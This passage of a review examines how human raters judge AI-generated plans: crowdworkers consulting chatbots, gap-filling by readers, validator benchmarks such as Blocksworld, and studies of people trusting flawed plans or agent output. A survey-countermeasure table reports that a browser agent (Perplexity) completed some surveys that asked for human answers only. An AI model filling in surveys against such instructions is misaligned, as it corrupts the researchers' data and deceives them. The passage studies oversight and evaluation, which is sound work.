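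Nakamura, Tan and Yean (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies with 165 crowdworkers, 13 language models and three trained coders. The crowdworkers agreed with the trained coders substantially less than the models did. The comparison may have slightly favoured the models, because the trained coders were the researchers themselves, who had drafted the instructions with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models tested. The crowdworkers disagreed most about the same texts that divided the trained coders, so carelessness alone does not explain their disagreements. Both groups would probably also disagree among themselves about plans for vague tasks such as "make breakfast".

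It is less obvious who the experts on household plans would be. A roboticist can judge better than a crowdworker whether a one-armed robot can open a fridge while holding a glass. But ordinary people are the right judges of whether toast counts as breakfast, because roboticists have no special knowledge of that and three colleagues from one laboratory will picture fewer kinds of kitchen than thirty strangers. *TuringAdvice* (2020) applied this reasoning to advice about everyday problems posted on Reddit. Three Mechanical Turk workers compared a model's advice with a person's and voted on which was more helpful. The researchers set a qualification exam, paid at least $15 an hour and gave workers feedback, and many workers said they enjoyed the task.

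Experts do not always agree with each other more than crowd workers do. Three language researchers who took Zhang and colleagues' hour-long test agreed less than the screened workers, with a kappa of at most 0.27. Three members of Gienapp and colleagues' research team did hardly better than chance on a sample of the answer pairs that their crowd workers had disagreed on.

Lay raters may judge the writing instead of the plan. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, reports that Mechanical Turk workers tend to judge generated text more by its form than its content, and that they find usefulness very hard to assess. Avoiding this can cost little. Karpinska and colleagues paid $144 to have workers rate 200 stories and $187.50 to have the teachers do it. A study of household plans could have lay raters decide what counts as finishing the task and have one or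 two people who know the robot check the steps.

### What raters expect

Raters may also be influenced by what they have heard about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 Prolific participants worked with a language model on three tasks, such as writing a message to an employer. Before using it, participants who were told that their model was stronger than it really was rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those told it was weaker rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed with use but did not close, although the quality of the finished work depended only on which model people had really used.

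Changes in the ratings followed whether the model had met the participant's expectations and how confident the participant felt, but had no significant link with the quality of the work. Some of the link with expectations and confidence may be artificial, because participants reported both their expectations and their ratings, while a separate model graded the work. Someone in a good mood would tend to give high answers to both questions.

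The effect should be smaller for plan raters, because they only read a text and usually nobody tells them who wrote it. Huang and colleagues hid the source, although the difference in style may have revealed it. The danger is greater when researchers judge the plans themselves, as in the workshop paper that preceded *CAPE*, because they may recognise their own method's output and know how well it is supposed to do.

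### Raters who ask a chatbot

Since late 2022, raters have been able to use a chatbot to do the work. Veselovsky and colleagues made the first estimate of how many do this in 2023. Using keystroke records and a program trained to recognise generated text, they concluded that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to write summaries. The workers in Karpinska and colleagues' study and the raters in the 2022 household-plan study did their work before ChatGPT existed.

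Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025. They suspected chatbot use when someone copied survey text and pasted in long passages from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted it. They suspected 8% of Prolific participants (four of 50) and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk, but could not confirm any individual case. Still, a gap that large makes late Mechanical Turk data hard to trust. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowds had noticed chatbot use. Many of those 44 took unusually fast work as a sign of it, but Xu and Malkin's suspected users were, if anything, slower than other participants.

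Xu and Malkin also tested several countermeasures, including some against browser agents, which are AI systems that can fill in a web form by themselves:

| Countermeasure | Result |
|---|---|
| Asking Prolific participants not to use AI | No suspected users among 50, down from four; the difference could be chance |
| Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk | At least 27.5% still seemed to use a chatbot, and 29.4% gave useless answers |
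| Asking people afterwards whether they used AI | 38.8% said yes on Mechanical Turk, nobody on Prolific |
| Asking for human answers only, tested on browser agents | Claude and Gemini refused all 60 times; Perplexity finished 7 of 30 surveys |

All of this concerns written answers, but plan raters mostly click yes or no. Clicking takes less effort than asking a chatbot, so people who would use one to write may click carelessly instead. A result from the drone survey is consistent with this. Only 67.4% of suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others, even though all the chatbots Xu and Malkin tried got it right.

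If raters consult a chatbot about a plan, the model being tested may benefit. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labelled texts in an experiment, and some of them saw a language model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions often adopted them, and they worked no faster but felt more confident. Models scored much higher when graded against these annotators' labels than against labels from people working alone.

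Keystroke records are little use when the answer is a single click. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a check that needs only the raters' votes and a chatbot's answers. To apply it to plans, a researcher would first ask a chatbot to judge them all. Among the plans the chatbot accepts, two careful raters will tend to reject the same bad ones. Two raters who copied the chatbot will accept all of them, so their votes show no agreement beyond what the chatbot's answers explain. The method scores raters on the agreement that remains after accounting for those answers, and it detected low-effort cheating in real crowdsourced data. With plans, however, an honest rater who overlooks the same missing steps as the chatbot would look just like someone who had copied it.

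## Plans that read well but cannot be carried out

An honest, attentive rater can still approve a plan that no agent could follow, because people make sense of a text by supplying missing steps, picturing a convenient setting, and assuming that whoever follows the plan has a person's hands and common sense. In 2023, critics of the household-plan study argued that human judges often fill in plans this way, and they used a program to check plans instead.

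### How readers complete a plan

Anyone who has taken a taxi knows that the passenger gets in, names a destination and pays. Psychologists use the term "script" for this knowledge of how events normally unfold. *Normative developmental vs. reverse developmental trends in memory distortion* describes how scripts lead people to form expectations and fill gaps. People also fill gaps when they read a single sentence. In an example from *Imagination Reduces False Memories for Everyday Action Sentences*, people who read that a karate champion hit a cinder block often infer that the block broke.

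*Understanding Moment‐to‐Moment Processing of Visual Narratives* describes an experiment in which Magliano, Larson and colleagues tested this with picture stories. Parts of each story had three pictures showing a starting situation, an event and its result. People who were thinking aloud mentioned the event 59% of the time when the researchers left out the middle picture, compared with 42% when it was there. In a silent version of the experiment, people looked at the last picture longer when the middle one was missing.

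The longer look suggests that people notice a gap but fill it in themselves. A rater who reads "walk to the fridge, grab the milk" may pause, picture the door opening and move on. But the people in the experiment were trying to follow a story, and raters told to look for missing steps might do better.

Writers leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention. *Modeling the predictive potential of extralinguistic context with script knowledge* points out that a remark about an extremely likely event can strike the listener as uninformative. Language models learned from text that people wrote for one another, so their plans probably leave out the same steps, and raters probably find the omissions natural.

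Readers also imagine someone, usually a person, carrying out the plan. A person told to walk to the fridge and grab the milk would open the door without thinking, so the plan would work. But the person would be supplying some of the knowledge that makes it work, and a rater may credit that knowledge to the model.

### A plan that fails at its first step

Planning researchers can rule out this kind of help by writing down all the rules of a small world. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a single hand arranges blocks into stacks on a table. Researchers write the rules in PDDL (Planning Domain Definition Language), the usual format for such descriptions. The action "pick up" requires an empty hand and a block that is on the table with nothing on top of it. Taking a block off another block is a separate action, "unstack".

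Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025, revised 2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, work through a plan by Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small Google model. At the start, block c sits on block a, while a and b are on the table. The goal is to have b on top of c, which takes two actions: pick up b and stack it on c. Gemma wrote four steps:

| Step | What it requires | Validator | Generous reader |
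|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up c | c on the table and clear, hand empty | Fails, because c is on a | Accepts it, since anyone can lift c |
| 2. Stack c on a | Hand holding c, a clear | Not reached | Accepts it; c is back where it began |
| 3. Stack b on c | Hand holding b, c clear | Not reached | Accepts it, imagining that someone picks up b |
| 4. Stack a on b | Hand holding a, b clear | Not reached | Should object, because a is at the bottom of the tower |

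VAL, a widely used plan validator, rejects this plan at step 1. A generous reader would continue to step 3, which achieves the goal, and might stop there. Even a person could not carry out step 4 without first taking the tower apart.

The plan contains three different mistakes. Step 1 uses the wrong name for an action the hand can perform, step 3 leaves out an action, and step 4 ignores where the blocks are. A pass/fail score does not distinguish between them, though step 4 is by far the best evidence that the model lost track of the blocks.

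### The benefit of the doubt

Huang and colleagues argued that large language models contain "actionable knowledge", meaning that they have learned from text how to carry out everyday tasks. Their main evidence was that raters judged the models' plans likely to work. They treated the plans' failure to run in VirtualHome largely as a wording problem that their translation procedure could reduce.

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan, Kambhampati and colleagues (2023) questioned this kind of evidence. They objected that plans for household tasks are hard to evaluate because nobody has specified who or what will carry them out, so human judges often give "the benefit of doubt" to a plan that is plausible but not executable. In an earlier version of the paper, they also wrote that such tasks have "no accepted world model", so a judge has no agreed set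 of rules to apply.

Valmeekam and colleagues divide planning into two parts. A planner must know which actions exist and what each one does, and it must put them in an order where every precondition holds and no step undoes another. They accept that language models are good at the first part, since the web is full of such knowledge. But they object that a wedding plan or a recipe hardly tests the second part, or that the people judging it are too forgiving to notice ordering mistakes.

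This largely agrees with Huang and colleagues, who mainly claimed that models know what household tasks involve. The two groups disagree about whether such knowledge should be called actionable if the model can't reliably put the steps in a workable order.

To test the ordering, Valmeekam and colleagues put the rules in the prompt and had VAL check the plans. They used 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, and 200 Logistics problems about moving packages by truck and plane. They also disguised Blocksworld by renaming its actions, so that "pick up" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program. These are the results for problems in ordinary English with one worked example:

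| | Blocksworld | Logistics | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1% | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 14% | 4% |
| People | 78% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-3, whose household plans had won 78% approval from raters, solved six of the 600 Blocksworld problems. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns, since a model that reasons should still solve the problems when the names are changed. The conclusion would be stronger if people had tried the renamed problems, because they might also struggle to remember that "feast" means taking one block off another. The human baseline is also fairly imprecise. Fifty people attempted one problem each and 39 succeeded, so the 95% interval for the success rate is about 65% to 87%.

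Valmeekam and colleagues also rechecked GPT-4's Blocksworld plans under looser rules, in which any action was possible at any time and no action undid the effects of another. About 61% of the plans then reached the goal, while under the full rules at most 36% did with any style of prompt. A rater who mentally supplies every missing step is applying something like the looser rules, which would have raised GPT-4's score by about 25 percentage points or more. The other 39% of the plans failed even under the looser rules, so missing preconditions were only part of the problem.

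GPT-4 did much better on Blocksworld when a separate program found its mistakes. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 problems it had failed and sent it error messages from VAL, a plan validator, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 41 of them, but with the same kind of feedback it solved only five of 50 problems in the disguised version of Blocksworld.

### The same kind of test in 2025 and 2026

The best models have since overtaken these results. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, revised 2026), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, created 360 new problems in eight domains and checked the answers with VAL. Some of their Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks. They compared language models with conventional planning programs, including Scorpion Maidu, which won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition:

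| | Solved, normal names | Solved, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's lead over the planning program Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. In one domain, Gemini solved 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 30, but in another, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planning programs also used a single processor core and far less energy than Gemini.

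The results on the disguised problems answer most of the 2023 objection about pattern matching. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so earlier exposure may have helped it there. But it never recognised the other four, and it solved only seven fewer problems in those than it did with the normal names. In another test, *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 96 problems in two domains, while two planning programs with a five-minute limit solved between 15% and 65%, depending on the program and domain.

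Other recent scores are much lower. In mid-2026, Armony and colleagues tested eight models on five sets of problems, using prompts from PlanBench, the benchmark that grew out of the 2023 work. Claude Opus 4.8 produced valid plans 54% of the time and GPT 6 Sol 52%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46%, compared with 68% on Corrêa and colleagues' problems, some of which are far larger.

The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Corrêa and colleagues gave the models PDDL, two examples and a list of common pitfalls. Armony and colleagues used four kinds of prompt. On average across their models, PDDL with one example produced valid plans 58% of the time, compared with 23% for English with one example. In 2023 GPT-4 had done better in English than in PDDL. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored 39% in the Satellite domain, which makes me suspect a problem with the prompts or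 the parser. Armony and colleagues also discarded 5,479 of 16,000 attempts because the model gave no answer, ran out of time or wrote something the parser couldn't read.

Of the invalid plans, 58.3% broke a rule at the first step. Armony and colleagues see this as a sign that models do not track the state of the world. But the prompt describes the starting state, so a model has nothing to track before its first action. Confusion over names, such as Gemma's use of "pick up" for "unstack", could explain some of these failures equally well.

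A low score on a formal test may also come from how researchers ran the model, even when the validator makes no mistakes. On the maze problems in *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 15% with reasoning switched off and 92% with a small amount of reasoning.

### What simulators and answer keys get wrong

Zelikman and colleagues called their automatic executability check "less insightful" than human evaluation, because passing it is weak evidence that a plan would complete its task. Parsel kept searching until a plan passed the check, so it found executable plans for all 88 household tasks. The 2022 method found them for 86, so the check barely distinguished the two methods. One of the executable plans for "Wash teeth" includes the step "open toothbrush", which a person would immediately notice was wrong.

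A model can also get a high executability score by copying the example in its prompt. In the 2022 study, VirtualHome could run 39% of the plans from the larger GPT-2 model but only 8% of GPT-3's. Huang and colleagues found that most of the executable plans from small models ignored the task and repeated the example, which was already executable.

A simulator can also reject a good plan because the simulator lacks a necessary action or object. In the 2022 study, the translation program sometimes ended a plan early when nothing in VirtualHome was close enough to the step GPT-3 had generated. Raters then saw an unfinished plan, so the simulator's limits lowered the human score as well.

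Simulators can also make a plan look more workable than it is. Before running a program, the original VirtualHome adds any object that the program mentions but the home lacks. It then tries different combinations of objects until it finds one that lets the character finish. This makes sense for producing animations, as Puig and colleagues were doing, but a robot in a real kitchen can't carry out a plan that calls for a missing cup.

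Answer keys have faults too. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes two problems with the key for Natural Plan, a Google benchmark of scheduling and travel problems. Some calendar problems have several valid meeting times, but the key lists only one. In the travel problems, the key counts a day of travel as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the departure city. GPT-5.4 scored 5% on these travel problems and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98%. Some models can therefore match the key, but GPT-5.4's low score may be due more to the counting rule than to poor planning. A human judge would probably accept either way of counting.

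La Malfa and colleagues found PlanBench's tasks and solutions well defined. Its problems also suit a validator, which needs no answer key.

### From "yes" to understanding

When a test is meant to measure an ability, psychologists call its validity construct validity. Here the score is the share of raters who said yes, and the ability is understanding a task well enough to act on it. Getting from one to the other takes at least five premises:

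| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Raters read the plan and took the question as the researchers meant it | Attention checks, agreement, comparisons of different wordings |
| They judged the written steps without adding any | Verdicts on plans with a step deliberately removed |
| The steps would work for a particular agent in a particular place | Validators, simulators, robot trials |
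| The model worked out the plan from knowledge that carries over to other tasks | New problems, disguised names, checks for copying |
| The model can use that knowledge while acting, including when something goes wrong | Tests with feedback or unexpected changes |

Ratings alone bear mainly on the first two premises. Huang and colleagues also counted the plans that both ran in VirtualHome and met their 70% cut-off for approval. By this stricter measure, the models' plans did much worse than the human plans. A rater could still have mentally filled in a missing main action, since a plan can run without it.

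Success on new problems supports the fourth premise better than success on familiar ones, but it doesn't show how the model found the answer. *From Pixels to BFS* argues that high accuracy on pictures of mazes does not imply visual planning. BFS stands for breadth-first search, a standard procedure that explores a maze outward from the start, one step at a time. Someone who only needs a route might not care how the model found it, but they would if they expected the same skill in a cluttered room, where the possible moves are much harder to list.

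A model's knowledge of a domain also does not always predict how well it plans in it. *MindTopo* (2026) tests models on reasoning and planning tasks involving spatial relations such as knots and enclosure. GPT-6 Astra averaged about 60% on reasoning and 50% on planning, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% and 4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 did slightly better than GPT-5.5 on reasoning but worse on planning.

Evidence on the fifth premise is thinner. The 2023 benchmark includes questions about what state a series of actions leads to and how to replan after an unexpected change. These skills are closer to what an agent needs than the ability to write one plan in advance. GPT-4's repairs are also relevant, but VAL's feedback identified exactly which step had failed and why, whereas a robot that closes its gripper on nothing may first have to work out what went wrong.

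A plan fails if one of its steps cannot be carried out, but the model may still understand the task. GPT-3 had no list of VirtualHome's actions when it wrote its household plans, so we can infer little from "microwave the chocolate milk" about whether it knew how to warm milk. When Valmeekam and colleagues listed the allowed actions in the prompt, the models used only those, so their remaining failures were better evidence of trouble with planning than an unrecognised verb in VirtualHome.

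## How often raters are right when the answer is known

A researcher can measure raters' accuracy by showing them plans that the researcher knows to be right or wrong. Two 2025 studies did this with Prolific participants and got very different results. In one, people who judged a robot's moves between a few rooms probably caught a little under two-thirds of the wrong plans. In the other, people who judged an assistant's plans for errands, such as paying off a credit card, trusted flawed plans as often as sound ones.

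### Robot plans in a closed world

For *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 people to judge plans for "gripper" problems, in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. Some plans came from Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, and others from the language model GPT-4o. Participants accepted or rejected each plan and earned a bonus for correct verdicts.

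To check a plan like this, a person has to track where the robot is and what it is holding. In an example from the paper's appendix, the robot starts in room 1. It has to take balls 2 and 3 to room 2 and ball 4 to room 4:

| Step | Robot is in | Left gripper | Right gripper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up ball 3 in room 1 | Room 1 | Ball 3 | Empty |
| 2. Move to room 2 | Room 2 | Ball 3 | Empty |
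| 3. Pick up ball 4 in room 2 | Room 2 | Ball 3 | Ball 4 |
| 4. Drop ball 3 in room 2 | Room 2 | Empty | Ball 4 |
| 5. Move to room 3 | Room 3 | Empty | Ball 4 |
| 6. Pick up ball 2 in room 3 | Room 3 | Ball 2 | Ball 4 |
| 7. Move to room 2 | Room 2 | Ball 2 | Ball 4 |
| 8. Drop ball 2 in room 2 | Room 2 | Empty | Ball 4 |
| 9. Move to room 4 | Room 4 | Empty | Ball 4 |
| 10. Drop ball 4 in room 4 | Room 4 | Empty | Empty |

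This plan works, but without step 7 it would fail at step 8 because the robot would still be in room 3. A rater who tracked the robot's position would notice the missing step, but one who only checked that every ball had a "drop" step in the right room might not.

Each participant judged two plans from the planning program, both correct, and two from GPT-4o, one correct and one wrong. On average, participants correctly judged 1.76 of the program's two plans and 1.52 of GPT-4o's two.

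These averages don't directly show how many wrong plans people caught, but they allow an estimate. Let a be the share of correct plans that people accept, and c the share of wrong plans that they reject:

planning program: 2 × a = 1.76, so a = 0.88

GPT-4o: a + c = 1.52, so c = 1.52 − 0.88 = 0.64

By this estimate, people rejected about 64% of the wrong plans. This assumes that they accepted correct plans at the same rate whichever planner wrote them. If they accepted every correct GPT-4o plan, they rejected only 52% of the wrong ones, the lowest figure consistent with the averages.

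The true figure could also be higher than 64%. Participants learned whether a plan was right as soon as they judged it, and they knew both plans in a session came from the same planner. Anyone who had just seen GPT-4o fail had reason to distrust its next plan, even if it was correct. If participants accepted only 80% of GPT-4o's correct plans, they must have caught 72% of the wrong ones.

The sample is also small. The averages are consistent with 29 people, one fewer than Chen and colleagues recruited. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of about 41% to 86% around the 64% estimate. Each person judged only one wrong plan in this part of the study, so the estimate may depend heavily on how obvious that plan's mistake was.

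The difference between 1.76 and 1.52 was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Chen and colleagues interpret it as a sign that people judge plans more accurately when the planner is more often correct, but somebody who accepted every plan without reading it would show a much larger gap, scoring 2 on the planning program's plans and 1 on GPT-4o's. The paper reports a very large effect size of −0.80 for the difference, but this seems to be a miscalculation. The test ignores people who scored the same with both planners, and the formula gives −0.80 only if all 29 people are counted as having scored differently.

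### Verdicts after a hint

In another part of the study, participants saw an explanation before they accepted or rejected GPT-4o's plans, and their average rose to 1.76 correct verdicts out of two. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations improve accuracy. But the researchers wrote the explanations by hand and included the answer in them. In one, they wrote that the plan was wrong because the robot never moved ball 4 from room 4 to room 1. The average therefore measures how often people followed a correct hint, not how well they check plans unaided. Seven of the 29 participants' 58 verdicts went against the hint, so some mistakes probably came from inattention or disbelief rather than the difficulty of the plans.

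Explanations can also do harm when they come from a language model that may be wrong. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against documents. A model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer made them faster but less accurate, because they relied on it too much. A tool that only found relevant passages also saved time, and people using it did about as well as those with the full document.

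Chen and colleagues also let participants choose a step from which GPT-4o would rewrite its plan. People then judged the new version without a hint, averaging 1.38. The drop from 1.52 could easily be due to chance (p = 0.285). Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan was a corrected one.

### Checking a suggestion before using it

Valmeekam and colleagues found fewer mistakes in 2023, when 48 Prolific participants solved a Blocksworld problem with a plan suggested by GPT-4. Three accepted an incorrect suggestion, and two of them submitted it as their own answer. The paper does not report how many of the 48 suggestions were incorrect. If GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems, as it did in the main experiment, about 32 participants saw an incorrect plan and about nine in ten of them rejected it.

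These participants had good reasons to be careful. The instructions warned them that the AI could make mistakes and recommended pen and paper. They also had to submit their own plan, which earned them $1.50 more if it was valid. A rater who only has to click yes or no can finish without working through the problem.

### Plans for everyday errands

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how people work with an AI assistant that writes a plan and then carries it out in a simulation. The assistant used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The 248 participants each worked through six tasks. After seeing each plan, they answered yes or no to whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome when carried out. About half could edit the plans first.

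The table shows the answers of the 127 people who could not edit, so everyone in it judged the same six plans. The percentages are calculated from the published results for each group:

| Task | Flaw in the plan | Quality (1 to 5) | Trusted the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Both exchanges in one step | 2 | 84% |
| Credit card payment | No step to look up the full card number | 3 | 84% |
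| Television repair | A last step that matches no available action | 3 | 94% |
| Weekday alarm | None | 5 | 95% |
| Return flights | None | 5 | 86% |
| Trip to Japan | None | 5 | 81% |

People trusted the three flawed plans 87% of the time, the same rate as the three sound ones. They were more likely to trust the flawed repair plan than the sound plans for the flights or the trip to Japan. Across all participants, including those who could edit the plans, the rank correlation between trust and plan quality was 0.056, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that trust always rises with quality.

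He and colleagues also calculated how often trust matched quality, counting a "yes" to a plan with a score of 5 or a "no" to any other plan as a match. Depending on the task and the group, the match rate was between 3% and 27% on flawed plans and between 75% and 97% on sound ones. They take this as evidence that people calibrate their trust better when plans are good, and report a correlation of 0.72 between plan quality and matching. But people who said yes to nearly every plan would produce the same pattern without calibrating their trust at all. The average match rate was 50%, the same as participants would have scored by trusting every plan.

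### What counted as a flaw

Whether these people were careless depends on what He and colleagues counted as a flaw. They gave a plan 5 points if it covered the whole request with all the necessary details, 4 if details were missing or wrong, and 3 if it did not match the intended actions. A plan got 2 for a "grammar error", meaning that a numbered main step contained two actions when the assistant could perform only one per main step. A plan that left out part of the request got 1.

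The currency plan broke a grammar rule that allowed only one action per step. Its second main step told the assistant to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars, and the assistant bought the euros and stopped. A tutorial had explained the rule, but participants had to remember it and apply it to a plan that made sense in ordinary English. The repair plan had a similar flaw. Its last step was to tell the user the reservation number, as the user had asked, but the assistant had no action for that.

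The scores also do not always match the results when the assistant carried out the plans. When nobody intervened, the flawed credit card plan gave the correct result 78% of the time, even though, according to the paper's appendix, the assistant could not complete the task without the missing step. The sound plan for Japan succeeded only 6% of the time, mostly because the assistant chose an itinerary that did not fit the request. Participants had answered a question about the outcome, so many who trusted the credit card plan were right, although the scoring counted them as wrong. The currency plan is the clearest case of misplaced trust, because it never succeeded unless somebody edited it, yet 84% of people who saw the unedited version trusted it.

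Six tasks are too few to show how often people miss flaws in everyday plans generally. With 248 participants, the study measured reactions to these plans fairly precisely, but only three of the plans were flawed, and two of those flaws came from the assistant's own format. All three flawed plans were for the tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier. That should have made participants more cautious, which makes it more surprising that they trusted the flawed plans as much as the others.

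### Editing

When people could edit the plans, average quality fell from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. Of the 121 people who could make edits, 104 changed at least one plan. The three sound plans dropped from 5 to about 4.6, partly because they already had the highest score and edits could only lower it.

Of the flawed plans, only the currency plan improved, from 2.0 to about 2.35. Fixing it took one click on a button that split a step in two, but the assistant completed both exchanges for only 10% to 13% of the people who could edit. The repair plan got slightly worse, although deleting its last step would have fixed it. One participant found planning difficult and mostly kept the original plans because "they looked fine".

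### Why the results differ

| | Robot gripper | Blocksworld | Everyday errands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Chen and colleagues | Valmeekam and colleagues | He and colleagues |
| What reveals a flaw | Tracking the robot and balls | Tracking the hand and blocks | Knowing what the assistant can do |
| Payment for spotting a bad plan | Bonus for a correct verdict | Bonus for a valid plan of one's own | None for the yes/no answer |
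| Bad plans caught | About 64% (estimate) | About 90% (rough estimate) | 13% |

The gripper and Blocksworld problems contain everything a person needs to reach the right verdict. The work is tedious, but anyone who goes through the steps with pencil and paper can be certain of the answer. To check the everyday plans, participants had to work out what a particular piece of software would do with each step, rather than read the text as instructions for a sensible person. Those who could edit were able to open the list of available actions with one click, but nothing in the wording of the currency plan suggested that they needed to look.

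Pay may also explain some of the difference. He et al. paid five pence for each high-quality plan and each correct result, but nothing for calling a plan bad. People who could not edit the plan could not influence it, so they had little reason to examine it closely. Nobody has tested the same people on both kinds of plan for the same pay, so the studies do not show how much of the gap is due to the tasks themselves.

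Plans for household tasks resemble the everyday errands more than the gripper problems, because raters usually can't see the limits of the robot or simulator. If raters catch only 13% of the flaws in such plans, a majority vote will catch even fewer.

### Asking people to name the flaw

A yes/no answer can also be right for the wrong reason, as when someone rejects a faulty plan because they dislike its style. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, avoided this by having 214 Prolific participants describe any problems in writing. Participants reviewed plans for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, along with drafts based on the plans. The researchers planted one error in each of three plans: an unsuitable step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps. An answer counted as accurate only if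 it identified the planted error, or found no error in a sound plan. Participants were accurate less often on the flawed plans than on the sound ones.

Some participants also answered a question about the plan before giving their final opinion. Those asked to identify an assumption behind one of the steps overlooked errors less often than those asked to imagine a key step failing, but neither group differed significantly from participants who got no extra question.

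A statistical model in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, reverses these results. It ranks the four versions of the experiment in reverse order and estimates that people were more accurate on the flawed plans. This could happen if wrong answers were coded as right, so the model's results are hard to use until somebody checks the coding.

In separate interviews, Ghosh and colleagues watched 12 people review the same kind of material. Four started with the plan, five started with the draft, and three consulted the plan only when they needed it. Raters who give a favourable verdict on a plan that comes with a finished product may therefore be judging mostly the product.

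People also sometimes judge an agent's work by its plan or process. Software developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) often judged an AI agent's code by how good its plan looked, because a plan is much easier to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people, on checking the work of a web-browsing agent. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had been reasonable. Participants found the fewest errors when they saw the process as a flowchart, and the most when they saw the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. An improved display helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident in the agent than before.

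Raters can put in more effort and still miss a defect if they check the wrong thing. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) ran tests and inspected a coding agent's output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. A plan rater could likewise read every step of the currency plan and never ask how many actions the assistant can perform at once.

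### Correcting a score for raters' mistakes

If researchers know how often raters accept good and bad plans, they can estimate how many plans are really good:

share of good plans = (share approved − acceptance rate for bad plans) / (acceptance rate for good plans − acceptance rate for bad plans)

Raters in the gripper study approved an estimated 88% of good plans and 36% of bad ones. At those rates, an approval score of 80% would mean that about 85% of the plans were good, a score of 60% would mean 46%, and a score of 40% would mean only 8%. A model that never wrote a good plan would still score 36%. In the study of everyday errands, raters approved 87% of both good and bad plans, so the score contains no information about how many plans are good.

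The correction also magnifies errors in the approval score. With the gripper rates, an error of 5 percentage points in the score becomes an error of almost 10 points in the estimate, even if the two acceptance rates are known exactly.

A researcher can measure both rates with the same mix of sound and deliberately broken plans that can be used to screen raters, but the planted flaws have to resemble the model's real mistakes. If they are all obvious, such as a plan that stops halfway, raters will catch most of them, and the correction will count the model's subtler failures as good plans.

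## Judging a plan before and after it is carried out

Planting flaws in plans tests how often raters spot a known mistake, but not whether the plans they approve will work. Testing that requires collecting ratings of written plans, carrying out the same plans and comparing the results. Few researchers have done this with crowd raters and everyday tasks. Raman and colleagues showed raters truncated plans, so the ratings already reflected part of the outcome. In SayCan, raters voted on plans without taking the robot's physical skills into account. The fullest comparison used research ideas and expert reviewers instead.

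### Research ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) started with 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models. An AI agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written 24 of them, and human researchers had written the other 19. Expert reviewers had scored the written ideas in an earlier study.

Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry the ideas out. Each got a random idea on a topic they had chosen, without knowing where it came from. They spent 103 hours on it on average and wrote a four-page paper about the results. Finally, 58 reviewers, who didn't know the sources either, scored the papers and code. These are the average scores out of 10:

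| | AI ideas: before / after | Human ideas: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 / 4.73 | 4.91 / 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 / 3.90 | 4.40 / 4.48 |
| Effectiveness (expected, then actual) | 6.00 / 4.13 | 4.83 / 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 / 3.41 | 4.60 / 3.97 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out, and lower on all four afterwards. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. Stricter reviewers in the second round can't easily explain this difference, since they would have marked down both kinds of idea.

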